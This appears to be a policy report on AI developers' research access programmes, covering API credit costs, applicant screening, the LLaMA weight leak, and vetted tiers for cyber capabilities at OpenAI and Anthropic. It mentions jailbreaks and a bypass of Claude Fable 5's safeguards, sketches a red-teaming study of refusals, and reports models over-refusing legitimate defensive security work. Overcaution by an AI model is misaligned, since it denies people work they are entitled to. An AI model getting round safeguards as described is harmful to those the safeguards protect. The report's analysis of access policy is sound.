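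Now suppose the researcher wants to test an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Before each step, the software usually sends the model the whole record so far. A run with 40 steps and an average of 50,000 input tokens per step uses 2 million input tokens, even if the model writes only 50,000 tokens in total. At that rate, 500 runs use 1 billion input tokens and 25 million output tokens.

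The table includes two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The price of GPT-6.2 Sol comes from Exame, and the price of GPT-6 Luna comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Benchmark, 5,000 answers | 500 agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $240 | $9,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $60 | $2,250 |
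| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3 | $112.50 |

A $1,000 grant pays for running the benchmark four times on Astra or 16 times on Sol, but for only 55 of the 500 agent runs on Astra or 222 on Sol. It could cover all 500 on Luna, but Luna is so far below OpenAI's best model that researchers studying what the best agents can do would learn little from it.

The agent figures are the most a careful researcher should pay, because much of the input repeats. OpenAI charges less for input it can reuse from a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed. The cached rate is $0.40 per million tokens for Astra and $0.10 for Sol, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If nine-tenths of the input comes from the cache, the 500 runs cost $2,160 on Astra and $540 on Sol. Storing text in the cache may cost extra. In September, OpenAI's *Pricing*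 listed a rate for storing text in the previous Astra's cache that was 25% above the ordinary input rate. A similar charge would bring the Sol project to about $590, still well within the grant.

In September, OpenAI also charged half price for batch jobs, in which a customer submits requests together and collects the results later. Batching works for the benchmark, where no question depends on another, but not for an agent, which needs the result of each step before taking the next.

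Experiments can cost more than the benchmark estimate, which allows 1,000 tokens per answer. A model that reasons at length can use many times more, and OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. Mynavi News reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent an average of $4.00 per task on Astra and $1.01 on Sol, with both at their highest reasoning setting. The benchmark estimate comes to less than five cents per answer on Astra. At $4.00, the whole grant would pay for 250 tasks, attempted once each. Researchers also make mistakes and have to repeat experiments, so they should keep part of the grant for reruns.

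OpenAI's September price list still included a 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The benchmark would cost $450 on that model, nearly twice as much as on GPT-6.2 Astra. A fixed grant of $1,000 therefore buys more question-and-answer research than it once did, but it is often too small for research on agents, which many current projects involve. A developer with $100,000 could make 100 awards of $1,000 or fund 11 projects like the Astra one at full price. A programme meant to support both kinds of research needs awards of more than one size. Anthropic allows larger awards in rare cases, while OpenAI's limit is $1,000 per application.

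ChatGPT seats avoid this arithmetic because researchers do not pay by the token. They suit a scientist who wants help with code, data or a literature review, but not one who needs to send a model 5,000 controlled questions. They also have usage limits, and their terms can change. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* described the launch offer, which let an approved researcher invite up to four colleagues from the same institution. The November offer allows two, who may work elsewhere. OpenAI let earlier recipients keep their original terms, which is a sensible rule for any programme with year-long awards.

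### Conditions on use and publication

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts grant recipients from its ordinary usage rules. This matters far more for red teaming, where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, than for a study of translation, because red-teaming requests resemble misuse. OpenAI lists red teaming among its topics of interest, yet a recipient whose account it suspends has to appeal through the help centre.

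Anthropic acts against an account when its rate of violations passes a threshold, even if the account holder has a research grant. People who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, and those already working closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. Asking an employee probably works well for those who can do it, but it favours researchers with contacts at the company. A developer that funds red teaming should agree on the permitted tests when it makes the award and tell the staff who police accounts about them.

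A developer can let researchers publish freely, or it can ask for advance notice, require a review period, or require its approval. OpenAI directs applicants to its sharing and publication policy before they apply. Notice is reasonable when a paper describes an attack that still works, since the developer may need time to fix it. Requiring approval would undermine the programme, because readers could not know which results the company had suppressed. A developer that wants a review period should set a fixed end date and limit its requests to security problems and confidential information.

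OpenAI may study how researchers use their ChatGPT for Academic Researchers accounts and combine this with public data, though it promises to publish only aggregate findings. By default, it does not train models on their data. Applicants with patient records would still need to check whether their ethics board and the law allowed them to upload any of it. For such work, Microsoft's credits to NAIRR included computing that complied with HIPAA, the US law on health information.

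### Expiry and renewal

An expiry date stops unused grants from accumulating, but researchers can lose credits because of delays they didn't cause. In its main call, Microsoft promised decisions on 22 September 2023, and the credits expired on 31 January 2024. A team had about four months to spend up to $20,000, including any time it needed to hire an assistant or get ethical approval. OpenAI's 12 months are more realistic. A developer could also count the period from a team's first request rather than from the day of the award.

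OpenAI will not extend or restore expired credits. A recipient who needs more must submit a new application. They can report their progress in it, which gives reviewers better evidence than they had the first time, but waiting for the next quarterly review could interrupt an experiment for months. A quick decision for projects that have met their stated aims would prevent this interruption.

Credits also stay with the original account and institution. A postdoctoral researcher who changes universities mid-year has to apply again from the new one. The rule helps OpenAI prevent people from trading grants, but it is more likely to affect early-career researchers, whom OpenAI particularly wants to support, because they move more often than professors do.

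### Giving out the weights

A developer can run the same kind of call and send successful applicants the model itself. Meta did this in May 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but researchers had to request the largest one and accept a licence that banned commercial use. Meta offered it to people in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Recipients could examine the model's internals and retrain it, which they could not do with API credits, but they had to supply the hardware.

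In February 2023 Meta used this approach again for LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and considered applications case by case. About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get them without applying. The smaller models needed far less hardware than OPT-175B, so hobbyists were soon running them on ordinary computers.

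Better screening might have delayed the leak, but the risk grows with every approval. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 recipients and 63% for 1,000. A research programme that wants many participants will find it very hard to keep a popular model's weights private.

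Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get around its approval process and defended its release strategy. It also asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights, but it could not recover the copies already made. In July 2023, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. People still filled in a form to download it from Meta, but they no longer had to propose any research. The leak may have made this decision easier by showing how little protection the application process gave. But it was probably not the only cause, because Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers to build on its models.

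### What the programmes publish about their results

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish acceptance rates or lists of awards and resulting papers on the programme pages for their credit schemes. Anthropic says it receives thousands of applications a month, but not how many it approves. For ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, OpenAI gave targets of 10,000 people in summer 2026 and 100,000 through 2027. Those totals include collaborators, so if every researcher had added the original limit of four, 100,000 accounts would have meant 20,000 research teams.

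Microsoft has disclosed more. *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* names ten award winners, and *AI for all* describes some of the work Microsoft supported, including a project at the Université de Montréal on designing molecules for new drugs. Although these examples show that researchers used the access for scientific work, Microsoft chose which projects to describe, so they reveal little about how often its grants produced useful results. NSF and the Department of Energy likewise named NAIRR's first 35 projects in May 2024, but a list of winners doesn't show which proposals the reviewers turned down.

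An outsider could get a minimum count of outputs by searching published papers for acknowledgements of API credits, but this would miss failed projects and papers that did not mention the grant. The developer already has most of the missing information. After each round it could publish the number of applications and awards by topic, country and type of institution, and the typical wait for a decision. A year later it could ask recipients what they had produced. It could do all this without identifying unsuccessful applicants.

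## Choosing criteria and screening applicants

A developer has to judge applicants by things it can check, such as a passport, a job or a written plan, because it cannot know in advance what they will do with a model. Whichever of these proxies it uses, it will turn away some people who would have done good work and admit some who lie well. Before choosing proxies, it needs to decide what it is trying to estimate.

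### Benefit against added harm

A reasonable rule is to grant access when the expected benefit exceeds the expected added harm. Expected values weight each outcome by its probability, and added harm is harm the applicant could not do with models already available. Someone who wants to write fraudulent emails can use an open-weight model, so refusing them a new one prevents almost no harm. Refusal could prevent more harm if the applicant wants to find unknown flaws in hospital software, because they may have no good substitute.

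Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is malicious, *b* the benefit if they are legitimate, and *h* the added harm if they are malicious. The developer should grant access if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

Suppose a legitimate user produces $10,000 of benefit and a malicious one does $20 million of added harm (both figures are invented). The expected benefit and harm of granting access are equal when the applicant's chance of being malicious is about 1 in 2,000. The developer should therefore refuse an applicant whose chance is 1 in 500 and accept one whose chance is 1 in 5,000.

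Nobody knows *b* or *h* this precisely. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, also treat access as a question of net marginal benefit, but they find that existing work mostly relies on theoretical risks and benefits because data are scarce. They also list easily overlooked harms of refusing access, including slower safety research. The rule is still useful because it makes reviewers state a guess for *h*, which others can challenge. The benefit should also mean benefit to the public, since wider access can bring a company more paying customers even when it also helps malicious ones (Kembery and Reed, 2024, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*).

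People can disagree sharply about what counts as added harm. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model with strong safeguards, apparently because someone had found a way around them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, the demonstration showed almost no added harm. It did not show what else the same bypass might unlock, which is harder to estimate.

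The rule also overlooks how one release can lead to others. If three companies hold equally dangerous models and one releases its model to everybody, the other two can each correctly say that their own release would now add little danger. The first company should therefore count the releases that are likely to follow its own.

### What each criterion can show

Developers use some criteria mainly to estimate the risk of harm and others mainly to estimate the benefit.

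| Criterion | What it stands in for | Usual check | Whom it wrongly excludes | How people fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Someone to hold responsible | Photo ID, live selfie | People without an accepted document | Borrowed, bought or forged ID |
| Institution | Supervision by an employer | Work email, staff page, phone call | Independent researchers, new charities | Stolen email account, sham organisation |
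| Track record | Skill and past conduct | Publications, references | Beginners, people changing field | Bought authorship, another person's CV |
| Purpose | Likely use | Proposal, interview | People with exploratory projects, poor writers | A plausible proposal |
| Country and ownership | Legal risk, pressure from a hostile government | Internet address, payment card, company register | People with no tie to that government | Reseller, foreign subsidiary, disguised location |
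| Security | Chance that someone steals the access | Questionnaire, audit | Small teams that cannot afford an audit | Untrue answers |
| Need | How much difference an award makes | Budget, list of other funding | Poor researchers at rich universities | Undeclared funding |
| Ability to pay | Serious intent | Working payment card | Poor researchers, people without a suitable card | Stolen card, a sponsor's money |

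Developers have automated identity checks more than checks on any other criterion. OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations in April 2025, and those that passed got access to advanced models and extra features on the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By October 2026 OpenAI had added a business check. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may compare an organisation's legal name, address and registration number with official records and ask what the organisation does. Depending on the product, OpenAI requires the ID check, the business check or both. Anthropic began checking some users' IDs in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic now has a version for organisations as well.

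An ID check makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name, but passing one is not evidence of good intentions, because fraudsters can also have valid ID. People can also fail the check through clerical errors. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge, reported failing after submitting a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the card, and then being unable to try again. OpenAI does not let staff override a result or explain a particular decision, though some applicants get a retry or an appeal, and those who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a process that allows several attempts and then provides a form for requesting staff review. This is a better design, because a bad photo has no bearing on whether someone is dangerous.

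Many research programmes require an institutional affiliation because institutions have safeguards that an individual cannot easily supply, such as an ethics committee, an IT department and the power to dismiss staff. But a university email address proves only that somebody controls the account, which is why fraudsters have exploited Anthropic's educational accounts. Confirmation from the department by phone, using the number on its public website, takes longer to get but is much harder to fake.

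Track record is hard to use as a criterion because skill increases both the benefit and the harm an applicant could produce. An experienced virologist could do better research with a model than a beginner could, but could also do more harm. Publications are good evidence of competence but weak evidence of character. References help more with character, provided the reviewer contacts the referee independently and asks about specific conduct, such as how the applicant handled sensitive data.

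Asking applicants about their purpose, which seems the most relevant criterion, mostly screens out people who are honest about a bad idea. A malicious applicant can describe an acceptable project. The stated purpose still gives the developer something to compare with later use. If a team that proposed a study of translation starts sending computer code, the developer can ask why.

Applicants' security matters because even an honest applicant can have an API key stolen, which gives the thief access to the model. A two-person team can't afford an external audit, but a developer can ask for cheaper measures that give much of the same protection, such as a separate key for each user, a second login step and a limit on which network addresses can use the key. The developer can enforce some of these itself, which is more reliable than asking about them in a questionnaire.

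Charging for each output discourages misuse that requires a lot of output, as Solaiman and colleagues note, but it also discourages poor researchers and barely affects a well-funded attacker. Academics have less to spend. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from a leading AI conference in 2021 and found that industry-affiliated groups used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did. Need is therefore a good reason to give applicants credits, but it should carry little weight in deciding whether to give them access to a dangerous ability, because being poor does not make them safer.

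### Country, ownership and nationality

Rules about location are the simplest to apply. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where people may use its services. In June 2026 the list omitted China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela, among others. It included Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen, so instability alone did not exclude a country. OpenAI may suspend people who use or offer its services anywhere else. It also blocks customers who use payment methods from unsupported countries.

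These rules can also affect people who have left an unsupported country. OpenAI accepts ID only from countries it supports, and a user in the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy* asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. If OpenAI uses the same list of countries for ID as for the API, it would reject a Russian passport even from someone who has lived in Berlin for ten years. OpenAI does accept residence permits, so a German permit might work, but someone who has only recently left Russia may not have one yet.

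A company can avoid a location rule by opening an office abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic added a rule about ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from places where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that such companies may have a legal duty to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve rival models. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make its policy on supported regions part of the customer's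 contract.

Indirect ownership is calculated by multiplying the stakes. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a Singapore firm, which owns 70% of a laboratory in Germany. The Beijing company's share of the laboratory is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which is over the 50% limit. If both stakes were 60%, its share would be only 36%, but it would still control the Singapore firm and, through it, the laboratory. Anthropic's wording about control appears to cover this case too. It does not appear to cover a Singapore start-up owned by Chinese citizens who live there, because the 50% test concerns companies and their headquarters.

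The rule will exclude some laboratories doing harmless work, and it does little to stop a company from buying access through a reseller, as the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation did. Still, a large company cannot easily hide its owners from business partners and regulators, so ownership is harder to disguise than an internet address.

Access can also be restricted by nationality. The US government's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to those on Anthropic's own staff, but not to Americans abroad.

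As it turned out, both would have lost access, because Anthropic shut off the two models for every customer. It gave compliance as the reason. Complying is difficult because a business's users share its API key, so the developer may not know who is typing or what their nationality is. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check any internal tool that passed requests to the models, as well as direct logins, since a foreign employee could reach the models through such a tool.

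*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply selected organisations that it had approved. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks. Anthropic had been able to comply with the restrictions only by excluding everyone, which shows anyone designing a screen the danger of adopting a criterion without a way to check it.

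### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because researchers want to use their confidential records about people's health, income and work. Staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes framework in the early 2000s to guide decisions about access. Under the framework, an agency assesses whether the project is appropriate, the people are trustworthy, the data could identify anyone, the setting prevents misuse, and the published outputs could reveal confidential information. The agency considers the answers together, so strict controls in one area can make up for weaker ones in another.

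For a language model, "safe data" concerns which abilities the applicant would get, and "safe outputs" covers both the text the model generates and the eventual paper.

A programme that requires an affiliation would reject applicants without one before anyone read the rest of their applications. For example, a freelance translator in Cardiff with no university post might suspect that a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Welsh than in English. She might ask for $1,000 in API credits and a promise that the developer will not ban her account for sending harmful prompts.

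Her project is to send the model 200 harmful requests in each language, ten times each, for a total of 4,000. None of them needs a truly dangerous answer.

If an applicant wants to study how a model refuses requests, the developer can make the project safer by asking her to choose requests that the model should refuse but whose answers are already easy to find, such as how to pick a common lock. She can then measure refusals without collecting anything dangerous.

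A freelance applicant has no employer to vouch for her. The developer can check her ID, call two clients who have trusted her with confidential documents, and have her sign an agreement. These safeguards are weaker than supervision by a university, so the other controls need to be stronger.

An applicant who studies a model's refusals needs only the ordinary public version with those refusals intact. Anyone with a payment card could send the same prompts until the developer banned their account, so giving her access adds little harm.

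The developer can restrict the setting by issuing a key that works only for this project, allows 5,000 requests and expires after three months. The applicant can restrict the outputs by agreeing to publish refusal rates without the harmful answers, and to report any method that works to the developer before describing it in public.

The developer should accept her on these terms. If she had asked for a version of the model without refusals, the case for accepting her would be much weaker. The developer could require her to work in a closed online workspace, and such restrictions can partly make up for a thin CV, but they would not help if reading a single answer was enough to do harm.

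### How many mistakes a screen makes

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious. A screen that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones would refuse 18 malicious and 499 legitimate applicants. It would admit 2 malicious and 9,481 legitimate ones.

About 97% of the applicants the screen refuses are legitimate, because legitimate applicants outnumber malicious ones by about 500 to one and even a low error rate affects many of them. The screen is still useful because it lowers the chance that an admitted applicant is malicious from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700.

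The developer could add a second review for everyone the first reviewer admitted, or an appeal for everyone the first reviewer refused. The table assumes that the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and decides independently, and that every refused applicant appeals. It values each legitimate user at $10,000, as before, and leaves out the cost of reviewing.

| Procedure | Malicious admitted | Legitimate refused | Net benefit if *h* is $20 million | Net benefit if *h* is $1 million |
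|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 20 | 0 | −$300.2 million | $79.8 million |
| One review | 2 | 499 | $54.8 million | $92.8 million |
| One review, then a second for those admitted | 0.2 | 973 | $86.1 million | $89.9 million |
| One review, then an appeal for those refused | 3.8 | 25 | $23.6 million | $95.8 million |

The second review does best when a malicious user can do $20 million of added harm, and the appeal does best at $1 million. Compared with a single review, the second review stops 1.8 more malicious applicants but refuses 474 more legitimate ones, while the appeal admits that many more of each. The two options do equally well when 1.8 × *h* equals 474 × *b*, which happens at about $2.6 million of added harm. A programme that gives out credits for a public model should therefore offer appeals, and one that gives out dangerous abilities should recheck the people it is about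 to admit. Appeals also take much less work, with 517 cases to read instead of 9,483.

Two reviewers are rarely independent in practice. If the first believes a forged letter, the second will probably believe it too. It is better for the second to check different evidence, for example by calling the applicant's employer after the first has read the proposal. An appeal should also consider new evidence, such as a clearer photo or another reference.

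Appeals give wrongly rejected applicants another chance to pass, but repeated attempts give malicious applicants the same chance. A malicious applicant with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven independent attempts. This risk supports OpenAI's rule that a person can verify only one account or organisation, though it is a weak reason to refuse a second photo of the same passport.

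The average error rate can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 500 of the legitimate applicants are independent researchers and the screen rejects 300 of them. The other 199 wrongful rejections are among the remaining 9,480 legitimate applicants, so the screen wrongly rejects 60% of independent researchers and about 2% of the rest.

A developer will not know the true error rates of its screening, because it never learns about the malicious users it fails to catch. It can estimate these rates by hiring testers to submit fake applications. To find out how often it rejects good applicants, it could give a random sample of the applicants it narrowly rejected access to a low-risk model and see how they use it.

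Applicants can also spot mistakes if they know the rules. Kembery and Reed propose that developers publish a grid with groups of users, such as governments, auditors and researchers, along one side and kinds of access along the other, and state the conditions for each combination. They complained in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without saying who counts as trusted. Publishing criteria helps people who want to fake them, so a developer might reasonably keep its fraud signals secret, but it has much less reason to hide whether it accepts applicants without a university post.

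### Experts and everybody else

If a developer gives all 100 of its research awards to computer scientists with strong publications on AI safety, it will probably get competent work on problems that computer scientists already recognise. But it will not hear from people in other fields, such as translators. OpenAI found that people misused its early API in ways it had not expected, and a developer that cannot predict misuse cannot easily tell whose knowledge will reveal it. People with the same training also tend to overlook the same things, so a hundredth computer scientist may add less than the first linguist or nurse. Besiroglu and colleagues make a related but untested proposal that public computing schemes support uncertain but potentially valuable research that combines approaches from different fields.

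Most unusual proposals will not lead to a discovery, and a developer with 100 awards and thousands of applicants still has to rank them somehow. Expertise is at least evidence that an applicant can run a sound experiment. The case for selecting applicants is stronger when a model has a dangerous ability, because each additional user adds some risk, and the chance of an unexpected discovery is hard to weigh against that risk.

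For ordinary credits, a developer could award 80 of the 100 places by ranking and fill the other 20 by lottery from all remaining proposals that are feasible and within the rules. At $1,000 each, the lottery places would cost $20,000. After a few rounds, the developer could compare the two groups' results to find out whether its ranking predicts useful research, which it cannot learn by funding only the applicants it prefers. For restricted abilities, it should not let a lottery replace the safety checks, but it can still invite applications from more fields and hold everyone to the same conditions.

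## Opening restricted cyber and biology capabilities to vetted users

A developer can let vetted users get help that its models refuse to give everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity is the clearest example of why a single rule for all users works badly.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, a thief who has stolen the code, or someone who has downloaded an open-source program that a hospital runs, and a correct answer would help all three.

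Defenders also need to do some of what attackers do. A security engineer who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, to learn how serious it is. The engineer then runs the exploit again to check that the patch works. Many companies also pay penetration testers to break into their systems. A provider with one rule for everybody must either help attackers write exploits or refuse to help defenders test patches. In August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

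A better classifier would not solve this, because the prompt does not contain the deciding facts, which are who owns the system and whether the owner agreed to the test. Vetting the user supplies some of this information. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's scheme to the checks that banks make on their customers. A bank confirms who the customer is, works out what normal activity looks like for that customer, and checks high-risk customers more closely. The comparison is good, but a bank can see where the money goes, while an AI provider usually cannot see whether the owner of a computer has consented to an attack on it.

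### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on code for hours or days by itself. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Approved users were still forbidden to use the model to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

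In April OpenAI added more tiers and began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. The model could also work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code, which helps people who analyse malware. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might not allow zero data retention, in which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests, because without those records it would know little about how people were using the model.

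OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to illustrate the access levels that applied in May. The first asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, OpenAI's system blocks the chat, or GPT-5.5 offers something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a vulnerable test server to run it on, and instructions. The second request is to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for the trusted user and offers to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a smaller group, writes software to carry out the attack and tries it on the local test server.

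The model cannot confirm that a particular test is authorised, because an internet address does not show whether the user has permission to attack it. At the highest access level, OpenAI therefore depends on choosing the right people and being able to trace what they did. It asks for stronger verification and limits members to approved uses.

In June, OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group, along with Patch the Planet, a project with security firms and open-source maintainers, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that the company introduced in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level blocks from a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol but keeps the refusals OpenAI trained into it. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

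OpenAI measured how often its models completed three kinds of request. The "advanced" requests include chaining several exploits together and getting around login checks.

| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Red teaming | Advanced requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% | 3.5% |

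Blue therefore greatly helps users who want to confirm a flaw but barely helps those who want to build a sophisticated attack. Through Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a standard test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, though OpenAI attributes the second result to the cyber model's shorter reports. Much of what OpenAI restricts is permission to use skills the ordinary model already has. Someone with a jailbreak like those the UK AI Security Institute found could, without applying, get much of what a Red member gets, so a trusted tier protects the public only as well as the ordinary model's safeguards do.

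Someone can also steal a vetted user's account. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. Its threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes stolen accounts and members who go beyond their approved work.

Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and ChatGPT subscribers and API developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI launched it with full cyber safeguards and planned to loosen them for approved defenders over time.

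At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's full cyber abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI planned to admit more people through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved. Individuals who do not turn on stronger account security get only the standard version. OpenAI is also adding restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

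### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with far fewer users and a stronger model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. OpenAI announced its additional tiers a week later, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider programme with Anthropic's much smaller group.

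Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could find software flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

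Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, 500 agent runs of the same size as those in the earlier research grant estimate would cost about $28,000, three times as much as on GPT-6.2 Astra.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet the company's security requirements and that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

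A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Anthropic sent most questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic opens most powerful AI model to public with safeguards* reports that existing Mythos customers, including Glasswing members, could use Mythos 5 without those restrictions. The public thus got the model's general abilities, while Anthropic decided who got the dangerous ones. A US government order soon interrupted access to both versions.

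In August Anthropic also widened access to Mythos 5 by adding it to Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Customers get scans from a stronger model, but they have much less freedom to direct it than they would through an API.

Meanwhile Anthropic ran a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for its public models. In April its *Cyber Use Case* form let customers ask for looser safeguards if Claude was blocking legitimate security work. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the program into three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

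| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

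No tier allows extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage, or attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

Anthropic asks for evidence that is easier to check than a statement of purpose. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show an official accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or a redacted sample of recent work, so a new firm cannot qualify by this route even if its staff are skilled. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier receive it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application, and rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

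Members need separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic approves services in which the member's own staff run the model and the client gets only a finished report or patch. It also considers defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which would let members pass their access to people Anthropic has not vetted.

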